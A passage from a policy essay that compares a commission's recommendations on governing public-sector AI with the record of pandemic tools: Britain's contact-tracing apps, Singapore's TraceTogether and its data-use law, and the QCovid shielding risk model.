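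The second body would arbitrate disputes over public-sector AI. The commissioners wanted quick rulings and pointed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a model. Governments and companies would opt in, with governments waiving sovereign immunity and companies giving up appeals elsewhere. That is a lot to ask of a government, and one that had not joined before a crisis would have little reason to join once it was in a dispute. The commissioners mentioned the "subjects" of AI systems among the parties to disputes but described the opt-in only for public and private organisations, so it is unclear whether a person whom an app had wrongly told to isolate could bring a case.

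The national recommendations are more practical. Governments should train their staff and, because training is slow, give them toolkits with good practices and simple decision matrices in the meantime. They should also disclose where they use AI and who supplies it, both on their websites and in central databases. A certification system would test products continually and keep a public record of government systems found inadequate. An emergency buyer could use that record to avoid a tool that had already failed elsewhere. But a tool made for a new disease would have no certificate at first, and the commissioners did not propose a provisional one.

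None of the recommendations addresses emergencies. The commissioners did not suggest a faster form of review, an expiry date for systems approved in a hurry, or the power to disable tracking, which Howard and Neudert had demanded in May 2020. Such rules would have fit naturally in the commissioners' toolkits, but they left the contents for others to write.

The United Nations General Assembly established something close to the scientific panel in August 2025. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers AI in general, not only its use in public services. Some governments have also introduced disclosure rules. In 2024, for example, Britain began requiring central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools that affect the public.

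## How the commission's claims compare with the record of pandemic systems

The commission did not study the three systems described here. The evidence on them comes from other researchers, ministers and public bodies, and much of it appeared after the commission had closed. The record of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales can be used to test the claim that democracies struggled to put AI to use. Singapore's TraceTogether is relevant to the demand for limits on data use and for systems that can be switched off, and QCovid, a risk model used in England, to the concerns about decision support.

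### Britain's two contact-tracing apps

When Neudert and Howard described struggling democracies in July 2020, Britain looked like a good example. It had just dropped one contact-tracing app and would not launch the next for another two months.

Fraser (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*, gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry a detailed account of both apps. Fraser is an Oxford epidemiologist who proposed the app, advised on its design and measured its effects, so the account is well informed but not independent.

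Fraser's group had the idea for a contact-tracing app on 3 March 2020 and presented it four days later to NHSX, the government's digital health unit. Test versions existed within about two weeks. The group estimated that half of infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time. Tracers making phone calls would reach many contacts too late, whereas an app could warn them at once.

NHSX began a trial of its centralised contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight in May. More than 54,000 people downloaded it, equal to 38% of the island's population. Users reported their own symptoms instead of test results, which kept the app fast and reduced demand on the new testing service. Between 6 and 28 May, 1,524 people reported symptoms and 1,188 people received warnings. Over the same period, manual tracers handled 160 cases and notified 163 people.

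The island went from having one of the fastest-growing epidemics in the country just before the trial to having one of the lowest reproduction numbers (the average number of people each infected person infects) just after it. Fraser said this was consistent with a large effect, but that such an effect was hard to prove from one small place. The island also received new testing and manual tracing at almost the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the app's effect.

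To Fraser's knowledge, nobody on the app team could access the data the app generated, and the researchers had to work from testing figures instead. The government had favoured a central server so that experts could use the data for research and policy. Users on the island therefore took on the privacy risk of that design, but the evaluators did not get its main benefit.

In June NHS Test and Trace, the national testing and tracing service, switched to the decentralised system that Google and Apple had built. Privacy was one of several reasons. Fraser also listed trouble measuring distance, the value of the two companies' support, a possible preference for one supplier over another, and the first app's unreliable performance on iPhones, which made up about half of the country's smartphones. When NHSX asked Fraser to model an app that could not pass signals between iPhones, Fraser advised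 switching systems if that was the problem.

*Answers in the App Store?* (2023), a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put more weight on the power of Apple and Google. A centralised app would have needed the two companies to change their operating systems. They instead offered an interface that worked only with decentralised matching, and so "dictated the technical design". This complicates the commission's account of a democracy constrained by its own law and public opinion. It also shows a gap in the commission's advice on procurement, since even well-trained buyers have little leverage over companies that aren't selling the government anything.

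The second app launched on 24 September 2020, and people downloaded it more than 10 million times in a week. Fraser thought the false start had caused little delay because the new supplier began work as soon as Google and Apple released their specifications, but that an earlier launch, while infections were low, would have done more good. Over the first year an average of 25.3% of the population used the app. Average uptake was 35.3% in the tenth of local areas with the highest use and 15.8% in the tenth with the lowest.

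### How many infections the app prevented

Fraser's team and its collaborators estimated the app's effect in two ways. One was a model that started from the warnings the app had sent. About 6% of the people warned went on to report a positive test, so the 1.7 million warnings sent in the first few months reached roughly 100,000 infected people. Suppose, as a made-up example, that isolation stopped each of them from infecting half a person on average. It would then have prevented 50,000 infections directly, plus the later infections those would have caused. The real model needed a similar assumption about how much people cut their contacts after a warning.

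The other method compared neighbouring areas with similar case numbers before the launch and checked whether those with more app users had fewer cases afterwards.

| Period | Method | Cases averted | Range | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Model of warnings | 284,000 | 108,000–450,000 | 4,200 |
| First three months | Matched neighbouring areas | 594,000 | 317,000–914,000 | 8,700 |
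| First year | Model of warnings | About 1 million | 450,000–1.4 million | 9,600 |

The ranges for the model show how the result varies with the researchers' assumptions. The range for the matched areas is a confidence interval, which does not account for bias in the comparison itself. Neighbouring areas can differ in ways that affect both app use and infection, such as how many residents can work from home. This may partly explain why the matched estimate is twice as high.

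In the first month, the team set a high threshold for warnings as a precaution, and the estimated effect was much smaller than in later months. This makes a real effect more likely, because general caution among app users would not obviously produce that pattern. The app probably prevented a substantial number of infections, but the exact figure is much less certain.

The estimates also leave out the burden on people who isolated unnecessarily. Officials set the app to match the manual tracers' rule, which defined a risky contact as at least 15 minutes within two metres. Fraser's group had proposed a rule that would adjust as evidence came in. The researchers later analysed seven million contacts and found that household and repeated contacts made up less than a quarter of the total but about two-thirds of detected transmissions. A rule based more on duration could have made the app more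 effective or cut days in quarantine by about 40%. The data needed for that analysis did not arrive in full until April 2021, months before the summer "pingdemic", when the app and manual tracers told very large numbers of people to stay at home.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on testing, tracing and isolation on 19 November. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that the country had been unprepared to run such a system, that people told to isolate had too little financial and practical support, and that digitally excluded groups had trouble using the apps. The country's directors of public health agreed with the Inquiry's chair that data collection and evaluation had fallen short (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). These findings fit the commission's description of officials as ill-equipped, but much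 of the weakness lay in laboratories, data sharing and support for isolation, which better software could not have fixed.

### TraceTogether and the promise about data

Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether phone app in March 2020 and later gave out Bluetooth tokens to people who could not or did not want to use it. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programme, said the data were "purely for contact tracing. Period."

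That assurance was wrong. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on police powers. The government changed the privacy statement on the system's website the same day. Balakrishnan then told Parliament that police had already used this power in a murder case, and admitted he had not thought of the code when he gave the assurance. By then nearly 80% of residents had joined the programme.

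This function creep required no redesign of the system because the police power predated the app and applied automatically to the new data. A privacy promise in a speech or on a website could not override that power, which is a good argument for writing limits into law before people hand over their data.

Parliament passed such a law on 2 February 2021. It restricted the use of personal contact-tracing data to contact tracing, with an exception for police investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data risked a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Agencies also had to stop collecting data and delete what they held once the government decided it no longer needed the system. Australia's Parliament had set much tighter limits in May 2020, within weeks of the launch of that country's app.

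The programme kept growing after the disclosure. Fraser reported that more than 90% of the population eventually used it, and counted Singapore among the best examples of an effective response. But from May 2021 people needed the app or a token to enter many public places, so the figure is poor evidence of trust. This requirement also shows why a legal limit matters more as a system becomes harder to avoid.

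The government dropped most check-in requirements in April 2022 and closed the programme in February 2023. The health ministry deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with the murder case, which the authorities kept in case of later legal challenges.

Britain's NHS COVID-19 app came to a similar end without a special law, closing on 27 April 2023. Much of the power to end the tracking lay with Google and Apple, which shut down the underlying system that September, as they had promised from the start.

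### QCovid and the list of people advised to shield

England's first list of people the government advised to "shield", or stay at home as much as possible, relied mainly on specific medical conditions. QCovid instead combined many risk factors. An Oxford-led team built it at the request of England's chief medical officer, and Ash Clift, Julia Hippisley-Cox and colleagues described it in the *BMJ* in October 2020.

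The inputs included age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, the deprivation of the area where a person lived, existing illnesses and certain treatments. One output was the risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it over a set period. Another was the risk of catching it and needing hospital care. The calculation has the form

risk = 1 − (1 − r)ʰ

where r is the risk for a reference person and h is the combined effect of someone's own characteristics. If r is 0.1% and the characteristics give an h of 8, the risk is about 0.8%. The team estimated the effects from past cases with an established statistical method, so QCovid counts as AI only in the commission's broad sense.

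The researchers fitted the model to the records of about six million adults and tested it on 2.2 million others from different general practices. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths in the test. Vahé Nafilyan and colleagues at the Office for National Statistics then checked the model on about 35 million adults in England. When it compared two people, it gave the higher risk to the one who died sooner more than 90% of the time. These tests were much better than those that most of the early models in Leslie's essay had received.

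Even when a model ranks risk well, most people on its high-risk list do not die of the disease. The main test group had around 1,700 deaths, and roughly 1,300 of them were among the 110,000 or so people in the top 5% for predicted risk. Nearly 99% of the people in that top 5% did not die of COVID-19 in the period. Advising all of them to stay at home may still be sensible, but that depends on how much isolation harms them and how well it protects them, and the model cannot be used to estimate either.

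In February 2021 the government used QCovid to add up to 1.7 million people to a shielding list of about 2.3 million. More than 800,000 of them were adults under 70 who were then given higher priority for vaccination. Shielding advice ended on 1 April, so many of them may have benefited more from earlier vaccination than from the advice.

Some of the additions were mistakes. Women who had had diabetes only during a past pregnancy received letters because the system treated them as diabetic. Where a record lacked a person's weight or ethnicity, NHS Digital, the agency that ran the assessment, made a cautious assumption that could put a healthy person over the threshold. General practitioners could review patients and take them off the list, but only after the letters had gone out.

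The researchers fitted the model to data from the first months of the pandemic, when many of the most vulnerable people were already shielding. Shielding lowered their infections, so the model could underestimate the danger they would face if they stopped. The virus and people's behaviour had also changed by February 2021. The researchers had planned for updates and later refitted the model, including for vaccinated people.

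QCovid supports the commission's concern about data quality and about how tools are used after their developers hand them over. It is also evidence that careful validation is possible in an emergency. The team took months, but the government still had a usable model before the vaccination programme had reached most people under 70.

### Two sceptical reviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that contact-tracing apps had some positive effect but judged their overall impact unclear. The government had not commissioned an independent evaluation, and researchers had little evidence on how people behaved after a warning or on how apps compared with manual tracing. The institute worried that apps might have displaced other measures. But England's app cost about £35 million, roughly 0.3% of the £13.5 billion for NHS Test and Trace, so spending on it can hardly have displaced much.

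On the first-year estimate, that is about £35 for each case averted, or nearly £80 at the low end of the estimate's range. These figures exclude testing and wages lost in isolation, but they suggest that the app was worth trying even if the researchers were much too optimistic.

The institute's evidence on inequality is firmer. In its survey with the Health Foundation, a fifth of respondents had no smartphone. Other researchers had found that Black, Asian and minority ethnic people worried more about how the NHS app would use their data and were less likely to download it. In interviews, some people imagined that contact-tracing apps could "see" their every move, although the British apps did not collect location data. A decentralised design was not enough to win the trust of people who did not know how it worked.

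The institute also praised Britain for enacting strong, specific rules for these technologies. This seems generous for the NHS app, because the health secretary had refused a dedicated law and the institute cites a government web page about the app as its reference for England.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, was harsher about Europe as a whole. It concluded that contact-tracing apps, AI and similar tools had failed to play a key role in solving the pandemic, according to *Group: Pandemic tech tools raise risk of everyday tracking*, a December 2021 Associated Press story in The Star. The group said governments had often adopted these tools without enough transparency, safeguards or democratic debate, and it feared that the public would come to accept such monitoring as normal.

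AlgorithmWatch's judgment conflicts less with the estimates for the NHS app than it seems to. An app can prevent hundreds of thousands of infections and still not play a key role in a pandemic that infects many millions. Fraser described the app's effect as a small, steady reduction in transmission, which delayed infections until more people had vaccines. AlgorithmWatch was also judging many countries and several kinds of tool. Fraser thought that most countries had evaluated their apps too poorly to tell whether they worked, so a survey of Europe would find little proof of benefit even if the apps had helped.

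Fraser and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed over who should measure the app's effects. Fraser argued that only a team working closely with the app's data could have produced rigorous estimates, and relied on peer review for scrutiny. The institute wanted independent research and the views of local health staff. Its criticism still applies even though good journals published the estimates, because peer reviewers can check a method but cannot collect the missing data on behaviour.

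### Which of the commission's claims hold up

The record best supports the commission's demand for enforceable limits on data and a way to end tracking. Singapore's ministers promised, apparently in good faith, to limit how data was used, but the promise failed within seven months. The case for regular evaluation is nearly as strong, because problems with the NHS app's contact rule and errors in QCovid's inputs were discovered only once the systems were in use.

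The claim that democracies were stuck needs heavy qualification. Britain lost months, but the app it then ran probably helped, and the design was more private than the one its officials had first wanted. Fraser's list of countries that held infections down until vaccines arrived includes Norway, Denmark, Taiwan, South Korea, New Zealand and Australia, all democracies. Their success does not show that apps were essential, however. When Australia closed COVIDSafe in 2022, its health minister, Mark Butler, said the app had found only 17 close contacts whom manual tracers had missed.

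Howard and Neudert's May 2020 preference for giving health data to public researchers also needs qualifying. They were right that research needed the data, but not all of it had to be identifiable. Epidemiologists learned a great deal about transmission from the NHS app's anonymous data, without anyone building a central record of who had met whom.

Other claims remain untested. The pact required every part of an app to be under public control, but Britain did not meet this requirement with the NHS app because the software that detected nearby phones stayed inside Apple's and Google's operating systems. QCovid came from a university team, so it is weak evidence about buying decision support from commercial vendors, the problem the commission gave the most attention. None of these cases isolates the effect of the software, so they also don't test the remark that governments less concerned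 with privacy had used AI with "some success".
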